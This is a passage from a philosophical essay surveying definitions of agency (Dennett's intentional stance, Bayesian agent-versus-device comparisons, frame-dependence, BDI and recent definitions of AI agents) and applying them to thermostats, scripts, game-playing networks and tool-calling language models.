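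Dretske's critic Daniel Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or design set up the connection. One answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. Butlin admits that this is unsatisfying, since whether they count is what is in dispute. He suggests that Russell and Norvig's notion of autonomy may add some support for Dretske's requirement, and he grants the requirement for the rest of his paper. The independence a learner gains from its designer does seem a better reason for it than wanting to exclude thermostats.

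Butlin thinks the requirement is too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories from labelled examples. It has internal patterns that correlate with pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" in response to them. It would count as an agent under Dretske's conditions, although it only labels one picture after another and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. Butlin's own requirement, that an agent be sensitive to instrumental value, excludes it.

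Because of that requirement, Butlin also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen policies. He holds that whether an output is an action depends on how it came about. A frozen game-playing network still presses buttons because a learning process favoured presses that led to higher scores later, so in his view it is still an agent after training stops. He also thinks a network becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning explains more and more of what it does.

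Engineers could record how the frozen network plays and then train a second network to copy it by supervised learning. The two might press the same button in every situation, yet Butlin counts the first as an agent and the second as a mimic, because the second network's training was never sensitive to what the presses led to. No experiment on the finished networks could tell them apart. The two also get the same result on Kenton and colleagues' test, since neither would adapt if the buttons were swapped. That test is more useful for predicting what a deployed system will do when its surroundings change, while Butlin's view better explains why the network presses the buttons it does.

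### Rules that change themselves

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also require adaptation, but they look for it in a system's inner workings. They think that definitions based on outward behaviour risk confusing mimicry with agency, and they divide systems into three classes by how they turn an input $I$ into an output $R$:

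- Class I systems have no memory. They may scale the input or add noise, $R(t) = \alpha(t)I(t) + \varepsilon(t)$, but anyone who knew the scaling could recover the input from the output, apart from the noise.
- Class II systems transform the input in a way that nobody can reverse, and they may have memory, but the transformation is fixed: $R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$.
- Class III systems change the transformation itself in response to their own outputs: $\mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$.

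Only class III systems can be agents, though being in class III does not guarantee agency.

The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" in class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in class II, but bang-bang control is the engineering term for switching something fully on or fully off. By the paper's definitions, both fit better in class II. A burning furnace shows that the room was too cold but not how cold, so an observer cannot recover the temperature from it. The thermostat described earlier must also store whether the furnace is on, and class I systems have no memory.

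The simulation representing the thermostat doesn't settle the question, because a regular square wave turns the device on and off regardless of the input. This makes the device more like a boiler on a timer than a thermostat.

Misplacing the thermostat does not affect the paper's main claim, because neither class I nor class II qualifies for agency. The example of class III is more revealing. It is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity according to its recent activity. Kagan and colleagues say that the device does not learn. A microphone that turns itself down after a stretch of loud output seems to meet the same condition. In both cases the rule changes with the system's own output, but the equation for $\mathcal{G}$ has no term for the effect of that output on the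 world. The microphone would adjust itself in the same way whether its amplifier was connected to a loudspeaker or to nothing. Kenton and colleagues require more of their mouse, whose rule has to change to suit the consequences of its choices.

The boundary between class II and class III is also hard to locate, because a changing rule can be rewritten as a fixed rule with changing memory. The two-value learner belongs in class III if its rule is said to change from "go right" to "go left", but in class II if the rule is always "go to the side with the higher number, then update the number" and only the stored numbers change. Kagan and colleagues use the second kind of description for the ordinary memristor, whose resistance varies with its history while its governing equation stays the same. But they put recurrent neural networks in class III. These networks pass a set of numbers from each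 step to the next, and after training, the rule for updating those numbers is normally as fixed as the memristor's.

### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

The language model that calls tools in a loop also has frozen weights, the numbers set during training. If a frozen policy cannot adapt, the model should fail the test along with the game-playing network. But its calls also depend on its growing record.

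Suppose a tool that used to add a line at the end of a file now adds it at the beginning. The model calls the tool, opens the file to check, and finds the line in the wrong place. If it then moves the line or switches to a different tool, it has adapted to the new effect of its action without any change to its weights. It can do this without writing out any reasoning.

This is a good objection to any claim that fixed weights rule out adaptation. Kenton and colleagues leave room for it by saying only that learned policies *in general* are not agents. But their method assumes that a system adapts between rounds, so the result depends on what counts as a round. A model that behaves as described adapts if each tool call is a round, but not if each complete run is a round and the record starts empty every time, because it will then make the same first mistake tomorrow as it made today. Some people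 with severe amnesia can likewise correct a mistake within a conversation and repeat it in the next, and hardly anyone would say that they are not agents. Adapting within a run should therefore be enough to call the model an agent during that run.

Butlin requires instead that an agent has learned to exploit the effects of its outputs on its later inputs. He argued in 2022 that models trained only to predict the next word, such as GPT-3, are not agents. Each word they generate becomes part of their next input, but this did not happen during training, so they could not learn to exploit it. A model trained by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, where each tool call changes what the model reads next and the reward depends on how the task turns out, would meet his condition. It would remain an agent with its weights frozen, even if it ignored the misplaced line.

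A sceptic might reply that the model only follows a fixed rule that already includes a response to misplaced lines. Many thermostats have a switch marked "heat" and "cool" that reverses their rule. A householder who replaces the heater with a cooler can flip the switch to signal the change, and the thermostat will then behave correctly. It would be strange to say that the switch makes the thermostat an agent. Its designer foresaw this one change and wrote the response in advance, so the thermostat relies on its designer's knowledge in the way Russell and Norvig describe.

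If anything separates the model from this thermostat, it is that the model can cope with more kinds of change, and that people wrote responses for few of them. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them, in ordinary language, that their actions now have different effects. A language model can also receive such a message, and nobody has to build a switch for it. Only intervention tests on a particular model can establish whether it then acts on the message, or notices an unannounced change for itself.

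## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

A thermostat cannot adapt to a changed heater, but anyone can predict what it will do by assuming that it "wants" the room at 65°F. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a system is an agent when describing it in terms of beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does.

The idea comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means working out what the system is made of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of physics. This always works in principle but is often impractical. Taking the design stance means ignoring the physical details and assuming that the system will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm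 clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what the clock will do when it is full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. A person who takes it goes through three steps:

1. Work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. As a rule, it believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available.
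2. Work out what it ought to want.
3. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

For example, one can predict that a chess computer will not take your knight because it "knows" that it would then lose its rook. Dennett also applied the strategy to thermostats, clams, and even lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. The strategy works even if these systems do not reason, because the person making the prediction works out what a rational agent would do in the system's place.

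In earlier work, which *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes, Dennett set aside the question of whether such systems really have beliefs. In *True Believers* he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. The word "voluminously" presumably excludes lightning, since we can predict only where it will strike by supposing it has a desire. The word may also exclude the thermostat.

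Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a more definite requirement he called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. A physiologist is unlikely to find one mechanism that covers all of these episodes and nothing else, so describing them as food-seeking captures something they share that a physiological description would leave out. One short rule for a plain thermostat already covers everything that the goal of a warm room would explain.

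A payroll program seems to fail for a different reason. The description "it wants the workers to get their wages" predicts its behaviour well in an ordinary month. But if the bank rejects a payment, a system with that goal would try another way to pay, whereas the program records an error and continues. The design stance predicts the program's behaviour correctly in both cases.

### Comparing the two descriptions

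Dennett gave no way to calculate which description is better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed one, leaving out the design stance for simplicity. The paper calls anything that is not an agent a device. An observer describes a system as a device by stating a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent by stating a goal and assuming that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it.

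Suppose the observer has recorded a series of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. Let $M_d(y \mid x)$ be the probability of those outputs if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules the observer considers. Let $M_g(y \mid x)$ be their probability if it is an agent, averaged over all the goals. If the observer thought at the start that the system was equally likely to be either, Bayes' rule gives

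$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons of different colours. As a device, the triangle responds to which of four directions it last moved in and to what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 contexts. A deterministic device always makes the same one of four moves in a given context, so there are $4^{24}$ possible devices, or about 280 trillion. As an agent, the triangle has only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both descriptions allow for some moves that don't fit.

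The results are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description scored 18.01 and the agent description 37.48. The difference of 19.47 means the device description made the path nearly 300 million times as probable as the agent description did. The agent description scored worse than guessing every move at random, which would have scored 25 × ln 4, or about 34.7.

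When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the device description scored 18.16 and the agent description 11.31. The probability that it was an agent was therefore

$$\frac{e^{-11.31}}{e^{-18.16} + e^{-11.31}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6.85}} \approx 0.999.$$

The two descriptions do well on different paths because they require the observer to learn different things. The observer starts out knowing none of the entries in the device's table, so every move in a new context has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move in all $n$ of its earlier visits to a context, it will do so again with probability $(n+1)/(n+4)$. A tight circle keeps returning to the same few contexts, so the predictions improve quickly. A goal, by contrast, determines the best moves everywhere on the grid, including in squares the triangle has not yet visited.

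The triangle doesn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. It once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the agent description still scored better than the device description, 72.04 to 83.53. But the formula only compares the two descriptions, so it can favor one even when both are poor. It gave a probability of 0.92 that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although random guessing would have predicted the triangle's path slightly better than either description.

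### Long mechanisms and short goals

On this account, a purely reactive system can be an agent if its goal is short to state and its mechanism is long to describe. Orseau and colleagues discuss examples from Dennett. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's colder than the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

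Their third example is AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network can choose a move directly from the position on the board, without searching through possible continuations. A description of its mechanism would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict a great deal. The network is therefore a strong candidate for agency even when it runs without search. The frozen game-playing policy described earlier would qualify for the same reason, though it fails Kenton and colleagues' requirement that an agent adapt.

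To make program length count, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each device a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This causes a difficulty because a device's program can itself consist of a goal and a general procedure for finding the best actions. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more extra bits than that procedure needs, however complicated the agent's behaviour.

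They consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, so a device would be penalised for running the planning procedure. But the agent description gets its best actions without this penalty, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest lowering the weight of each goal from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$. These changes are sensible, but an observer who made different ones could classify a borderline system differently.

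### Few choices and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison fails when a system has very few possible behaviours. A single choice between left and right takes one bit to describe, and no goal can shorten that description.

Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, repeating the same choice does not help distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose a mouse goes right in all of $n$ identical trials, and the observer considers two goals, being on the left and being on the right. The device and agent descriptions both give this record a probability of $1/(n+1)$, so the probability that the mouse is an agent remains one half however many trials there are.

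Having only two actions matters much less if the situation varies. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, which is on the left in ten trials and on the right in ten others, and the mouse goes to it every time. The device's table needs a separate entry for each side, so the device description gives the record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The single goal of reaching the cheese covers both sides and gives the record a probability of 1/21. The probability of an agent is now 121/142, or about 0.85. The objection therefore applies to systems that face very few situations, not to every system with few actions.

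Their other objection is that the comparison is based only on what a system actually does, so an accident could count as agency, as with the rock that blocks a pipe. The rock is a weak counterexample, because the device description, "it stays where it is", is at least as short as "it wants to stop the water" and should do just as well.

The frozen game-playing policy is a harder case. "It wants a high score" predicts its play well until someone swaps the buttons, and an observer who had seen only normal play would have no warning that the prediction would fail. But the observer could swap the buttons deliberately and include the results in $x$ and $y$. The objection is a good reason to run intervention tests before applying Bayes' rule, but the rule can use their results.

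A defender of the intentional stance might say that the network still wants a high score but falsely believes that the buttons work as before. Dennett allows us to attribute false beliefs to a system if we can explain how it acquired them. This false belief is easy to explain just after the swap, but it is much less plausible after a thousand wrong presses, all visible on the screen.

### A goal for every behaviour

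An observer who can attribute any goal to a system can describe anything as an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every series of inputs. The theorist may attribute to it any goal and any beliefs about its surroundings, however mistaken. The paper proves that for every deterministic system, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its actual behaviour the only optimal behaviour.

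The method is to suppose that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it ever does anything other than what it does. A payroll program, for example, might be described as believing that it can succeed only by issuing the exact payslips it issues. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and see it as a challenge to tests like Orseau's, which look for something special in the behaviour of agents.

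The theorem defeats any definition that counts a system as an agent if *some* goal fits it. It is a much weaker objection to comparing descriptions, because the payroll program's supposed belief has to list everything the program does. The belief is therefore at least as long as a description of the mechanism, and has no advantage once length counts. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a belief would often help explain a real agent. They admit that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another, and suspect that the way to do so involves limits on memory and computation.

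Millhouse (2021) offers a related way to exclude contrived interpretations. He counts a pattern as well instantiated in a physical system only if a short program can compute the interpretation of that system. A program that interpreted a rock as a chess player would be long, because it would have to contain all the rules and strategy itself.

Ordinary goals can also be hard to identify. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

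Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system avoids this problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, since the tasks were artificial and the classifier received only raw weights. More recently, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal representations. One reason to combine them is that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it.

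*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with the same problem by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means it did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1. The researchers still have to choose the task and decide which capabilities are relevant. A score above 1 would show that they had misjudged those capabilities.

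### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this argument from goals to the whole of agency. They start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions, and argue that nobody can apply any of the four without first making a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. For a learning program that uses a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the entire network or only its last few layers. The program's best policy can depend on which one chooses.
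- An agent is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down does not start its own fall. Telling the two apart takes a causal model, and the answer depends on which variables the model contains. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method.
- An agent has a goal. One could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from these.
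- An agent adapts. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, since it responds differently to different inputs. If only a change in the policy itself counts, it is not.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame. A thermostat may well be an agent in a frame where any change in output counts as adapting, but not in one where only a change to its rule counts. The dispute over whether frozen policies are agents also seems to be partly about frames, because the answer changes when the system's boundary includes the training process.

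Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a precise definition of a frame to later work. It also doesn't show that every system's status as an agent depends on the choice of frame, only that many systems allow more than one reasonable choice. A person is probably an agent in every frame that anyone has a good reason to use, and a falling stone is probably not an agent in any of them.

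### Relative and arbitrary

Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so not an objective feature of anything. Abel and colleagues are open to this objection because they call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary.

But a property can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat. Both are facts about the passenger, and a claim about the speed can be wrong once the frame is specified. Anyone using Kagan and colleagues' own classes must make a similar choice, between describing a system as having a changing rule and describing it as having a fixed rule with changing memory.

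Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that patterns can be objective, using the example of a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black bars with a few misprints, someone can describe the bars and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate one dot among 900, so listing nine misprints would add only 90 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the dots is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different senses or interests might notice different patterns in the same dots, but looking for a pattern would not make it exist.

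He thinks beliefs and goals are patterns of this kind. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage from *True Believers* in which a Martian charts the physical paths that events on Earth could take. An Earthling's prediction about people comes true whichever path events follow. This would amaze anyone without the intentional stance, because the physical account doesn't show what the paths have in common.

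In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, an observer's judgement of whether the triangle was an agent or a device would depend on which agent description they used. The triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching it. The device description scored 64.49, where a lower score means a better prediction. An agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, so an observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would be almost certain that the triangle was a device. An agent description that allowed changes of goal scored 30.30, so an observer who used it would be almost certain that the triangle was an agent. The second observer's judgement is better supported, because allowing for changes of goal predicted the path far better than either of the other descriptions.

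This is a good reason to compare frames by how well they predict, and Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's stance could become a principle for choosing between them. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a more recent mathematical account of agency, also accepts that its results depend on earlier choices, including what counts as outside the system, which things count as objects, and how far ahead to look. The paper denies that this dependence is "an arbitrary observer effect" and compares systems only when those choices match.

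The comparison with speed isn't perfect, because physicists can convert a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and nobody has a similar rule for agency. Better prediction may not settle every choice of description either. An accountant may want to know how often an invoice script pays the wrong supplier, while an engineer wants to know how it will handle a new file format, and they may need different descriptions. If they agree on what to predict, they can check whether "it wants to pay every valid invoice once" predicts the script's behavior better than its flowchart does, for example by sending it a valid invoice in a format that no branch covers. Someone relying on the flowchart would expect the script to pass the invoice to a clerk, while someone relying on the goal would expect it to look for another way to pay.

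## The view that an agent must work out its own course of action

Some writers reserve the word "agent" for systems that work out for themselves what to do. This excludes the invoice script, which passes an unreadable file to a clerk because its programmers decided that it should. It also excludes a thermostat, for the same reason.

The argument for this higher bar is that the word "agent" should distinguish some things from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that in a very broad sense agency is virtually everywhere, since anything that changes something else can be said to act on it. Definitions that include thermostats are narrower, but they still group a thermostat with a language model that has access to a company's accounts. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that such systems differ in a way that matters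 to engineers. People can inspect a rule that was fixed before a system runs, however complicated its results. But if somebody asks the model to find out why payments to a supplier arrive late and fix the problem, it may read the ledger, search old emails and change a payment date. Nobody can inspect that course of action beforehand because it does not exist yet.

One could keep the wide definition and add adjectives. Franklin and Graesser describe Brustoloni's classification of agents into regulation agents, which react to each input and neither plan nor learn; planning agents; and adaptive agents, which plan and learn. A thermostat would be a regulation agent. The adjectives would work well if people used them, but they mostly don't. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who say "agents" seem to assume everyone else shares their definition.

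Some writers who want a stricter definition of an agent require reasoning, some require mental states such as beliefs and intentions, and some require only that the system choose its next step as it runs. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

### Reasoning

Barbara Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist at Stanford, included reasoning in her 1995 definition of intelligent agents. Her agents continuously perceive changing conditions in their environment, act to affect those conditions, and reason "to interpret perceptions, solve problems, draw inferences, and determine actions".

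How much Hayes-Roth's definition excludes depends on what counts as reasoning. Franklin and Graesser note that if the word is interpreted broadly, her design allows reflex actions as well as planned ones. Poole and Mackworth use the broadest reading, under which even a thermostat reasons and the definition excludes almost nothing.

On a narrow reading, an agent must draw inferences before it acts. That excludes the thermostat but leaves the status of the tool-calling model unknown, because its logs contain only calls and results, not any inferences the network may have drawn before a call. Agency may depend on such hidden inferences, but then the people who run the system could not tell from its logs whether it is an agent.

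Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a system works out its own course of action. Even if the model in the e-mail workflow writes a page of reasoning before it drafts each reply, the code still determines that drafting comes next and filing comes after that.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Wooldridge and Jennings described a strong notion of agency as well as a weak one. An agent in the strong sense has all the properties of the weak notion, and people also conceive of it or build it using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as belief and intention.

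The best-known designs of this kind are belief-desire-intention, or BDI, systems. Beliefs are the system's information about its surroundings, desires are states of affairs it might pursue, and intentions are the ones it has committed to. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning to explain the role of commitment. An agent with an intention considers only options that fit what it has already decided, so it does not reconsider every possible action at every moment. For example, a program that intends to pay a supplier on Friday would not consider spending the same money on Thursday. Many BDI programs, however, choose their plans from a library that programmers wrote, so they can have intentions in the designers' sense and still follow steps that somebody else laid down.

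Philosophers have a related requirement. What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception of agency defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act intentionally. The encyclopedia traces this conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this view, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. For example, someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar without knowing that he is there. Alerting him is still her action, because the same event is intentional under the description "turning on the light".

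The standard theory adds that an action is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states, typically a goal and a belief about how to reach it, make the action reasonable from the agent's point of view. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the weight. This intention unnerves him so much that he loses his hold. His intention caused the movement he intended, but losing his hold was not an action.

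The invoice script also has stored states that cause what it does. It might store a record that an invoice is unpaid and a setting to pay valid invoices, which together lead to a payment. Anyone who follows Dennett can call these a belief and a desire if that helps to predict the script. Most supporters of the standard theory also require internal states that represent the world, and Anscombe and Davidson emphasised that an agent must be able to use what those states represent as premises in practical reasoning. The script's record has an effect only in the branches that programmers wrote for it, whereas a clerk who believes that the invoice is unpaid can also use that belief to explain an angry phone call from the supplier.

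A language model can use the same record in many unplanned ways, so it does better than the script. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from obvious that artificial systems have internal states of the right kind. Davidson held that these states require command of a language, and so he thought that only humans have them. That requirement excludes dogs, but current language models seem, at least on the surface, to meet it.

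### Control of the steps

*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, defines an agent as a system in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. It distinguishes agents from workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths that developers wrote beforehand. The definition requires neither reasoning nor mental states. The guide recommends agents for open-ended problems, where developers cannot predict how many steps the work will take.

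A model can meet this definition without any written reasoning. Suppose someone asks it to correct a misspelt company name in a folder of documents. It calls a search tool, which returns four files. It opens and corrects each one, searches again, finds nothing and returns its final answer. Every turn before that answer contained only a tool call, but the model, not a developer, chose the sequence of calls and decided when to stop.

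The guide says that agents plan, and it links their arrival to models' progress in reasoning. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, attributes agents' power to "autonomous reasoning and tool selection". These remarks describe what typical agents can do, but the definition of an agent does not require these abilities.

Some of the guide's own examples are hard to classify. In one workflow, a central model splits a task into subtasks that nobody defined in advance, hands them to other models and combines the results. Anthropic still calls this a workflow, presumably because code fixes the order of those steps. But an agent also runs inside fixed code, often with a maximum number of rounds, so the difference is one of degree. An agent's model decides which tools to use, in what order and how often, whereas the workflow's central model decides the content of stages that developers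 arranged.

Controlling its own steps can't be enough to make a program an agent either, because its choices also have to serve a goal. A program that picked its next tool at random would follow a course that nobody had planned, but it would not be working anything out.

### Three recent definitions

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, start from Kenton and colleagues' idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They define what they call functional agency by three conditions:

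- The system generates actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
- It has an outcome model, meaning that it can represent relationships between actions and outcomes.
- When those relationships change, it can adapt in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

A thermostat fails the second condition because the link between the furnace and the temperature is only implicit in its design. An autonomous car meets it by modelling how steering and braking affect its position and speed. Miehling and colleagues rank outcome models on a scale that runs from correlations, through predictions of what an action would do, to judgements about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They put language models at the lowest level, where the correlations are between prompts and responses.

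If correlations are enough for an outcome model, an agent can have one without reasoning. The Q-learner with the two doors would meet the condition, because its stored values link each door to later reward. A model in a tool loop arguably has more evidence about the effects of its actions, because it can change a file and then inspect the result.

Ferreira's definition of minimal agenthood, from September 2026, has five elements:

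- standing intent, or commitments that organise behaviour over time;
- situated perception, which covers the system's surroundings and its own condition;
- significance appraisal, which weighs what matters now in light of those commitments;
- constrained selection among permitted behaviours;
- feedback that revises the system's state or later behaviour.

A system that completely lacks any one of these elements is not an agent, however capable it is.

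Appraisal is the most distinctive element. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that receives three signals almost at once. Something important has gone wrong at its user's workplace, relatives are writing about an event at school, and a health monitor shows that the user has been still for hours. The problem at work should come first, unless the relatives are writing that a child is on the way to hospital. A fixed rule such as "interrupt for work warnings" would miss this exception.

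In the formal version, appraisal includes an estimate $\widehat{\Delta}_t(b)$ of what each available behaviour $b$ would bring about. Estimating and comparing results is reasoning in the broad sense, so this definition comes closer than functional agency to requiring reasoning. But the theory does not specify what kind of computation produces the estimate, so a network could do all of this internally without writing out any steps. The paper reports no experiments.

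Foster's October 2026 definition describes an agent by four components, $(G, \Pi, M, E)$. $G$ is a goal, which may be incomplete or change over time. $M$ is memory that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour. $E$ is the set of available actions and observations. $\Pi$ is a policy generator, which determines courses of action at run time. It can output a whole plan or a single action, so the definition doesn't require the system to write a plan down.

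Foster places systems on a continuum from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable settings and then planners, to open-ended policy generators, and reserves the term "agency" for the last of these. This restriction is meant to exclude software such as a Kubernetes operator, which manages other programs on a cluster of servers. The operator compares the state it observes with the state somebody asked for and applies known corrections, much as a thermostat does.

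Classical planners work out what to do, but they aren't open-ended policy generators, because engineers have to describe the possible states, the actions and their effects beforehand. One example is the Remote Agent, a spacecraft control program from about 25 years ago, which made plans in response to its goals and to changing conditions on board. A language model with unfamiliar tools, by contrast, may have to find out what a tool does while using it. By this standard, a chess program that searches millions of positions isn't an open-ended policy generator either, because its programmers gave it the complete rules of the game.

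Foster acknowledges that a language model with frozen weights is a fixed function, so its policy exists before the run, just as a thermostat's does. But the model's designers did not write a list of the situations it will meet and the right response to each. "Generated at run time" is therefore better understood to mean that people had to specify little in advance, not that no rule existed.

The papers themselves judge only a few cases like the six introduced at the start. Applying their conditions to all six gives these results:

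| System | Functional agency | Minimal agenthood | Generated courses of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Excluded: no outcome model | Excluded: it weighs nothing | Excluded: fixed steps |
| Thermostat | Excluded: no outcome model, cannot adapt | Excluded: fixed threshold | Excluded: fixed rule |
| Invoice script | Excluded: keeps resending even if that does harm | Excluded: fixed triggers | Excluded: follows written branches |
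| Frozen game-playing policy | Probably excluded: cannot adjust to swapped buttons | Probably excluded: results no longer revise it | Probably excluded: cannot take on a new goal |
| Language-model workflow | Excluded: never learns what its replies lead to | Excluded: results do not revise it | Excluded: code fixes the course |
| Language model calling tools in a loop | Included if it adapts to the results of its calls | Probably included | Included if the record of one run counts as memory |

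Of the systems this view excludes, the game-playing policy is the least certain case. Miehling and colleagues credit an autonomous car with adapting because it drives differently in different conditions, and a frozen network also plays differently in different situations. But their third condition concerns changes in what actions lead to, and the network doesn't meet it. Ferreira gives a self-play game agent as an example of an autonomous agent, but self-play is a training method in which a program improves by playing against itself, and the frozen network has stopped improving. Foster concedes that learned policies are harder to classify because they can behave in ways their designers never anticipated, but a network trained to win will still play to win if someone asks it to lose.

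Whether the tool-calling model has the memory Foster's definition requires depends on what counts as an interaction. If each tool call is an interaction, the model's growing record persists across interactions. If an interaction is a whole conversation, a model that starts every run with an empty record lacks the required memory. None of the three definitions excludes the model merely because it writes out no reasoning.

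### Habit, reflex and minimal agency

People do many things without working anything out first. A driver changes gear in the middle of a conversation, and a jazz musician answers another player's phrase with no time to deliberate. Some philosophers and roboticists call this skilled coping, and explain it by the person's dispositions and direct guidance from the situation, without mental representations. They argue that a separate representation for every such movement would require an implausible amount of information processing. If they are right, requiring reasoning or mental states for agency would exclude much of what people do.

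The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual replies. The standard theory doesn't require conscious deliberation, so an intention can cause a movement while the person is thinking about something else. Stored motor routines can control the details of the movement. Habits also usually serve some longer-term purpose, so a full explanation of the gear change would mention that the driver means to get to work. These replies deal well with human habits, but they don't help with simple organisms that have no long-term plans.

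Reflexes are less of a problem. When a puff of air makes someone blink, no intention causes the blink, so the standard theory doesn't count it as an action, and few people would. The person is still an agent because they can act intentionally at other times. Hayes-Roth's requirement makes more sense if it also concerns a capacity, so that an agent must be able to reason but need not do so before every action. A language model that can write out its reasoning might then count as an agent even when a developer has set it to return only tool calls, while a network that could never reason would not count, even if it produced identical logs.

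A more radical answer is that some agents cannot reason at all. Barandiaran and colleagues' bacterium, for example, keeps itself alive without representing a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconciles this minimal agency with the standard theory by treating the theory as an account of intentional agency, a central kind of agency that leaves room for more basic kinds. Some philosophers want to explain all agency without representations, but they have trouble explaining long-term plans. It is hard to see how someone could save for ten years to buy a house without representing the house in some way.

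Minimal agency is a good reason to doubt that every agent must reason, but a thermostat still doesn't qualify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, minimal agency requires a system to maintain itself through its metabolism, which artificial systems don't do. Requiring an agent to control its steps in pursuit of a goal fits the human cases better than requiring it to reason, since a jazz musician who never stops to deliberate still plays a solo that nobody wrote. But that requirement would probably exclude a bacterium, whose turns follow a rule about as fixed as a thermostat's.

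## Whether a large enough script becomes an agent

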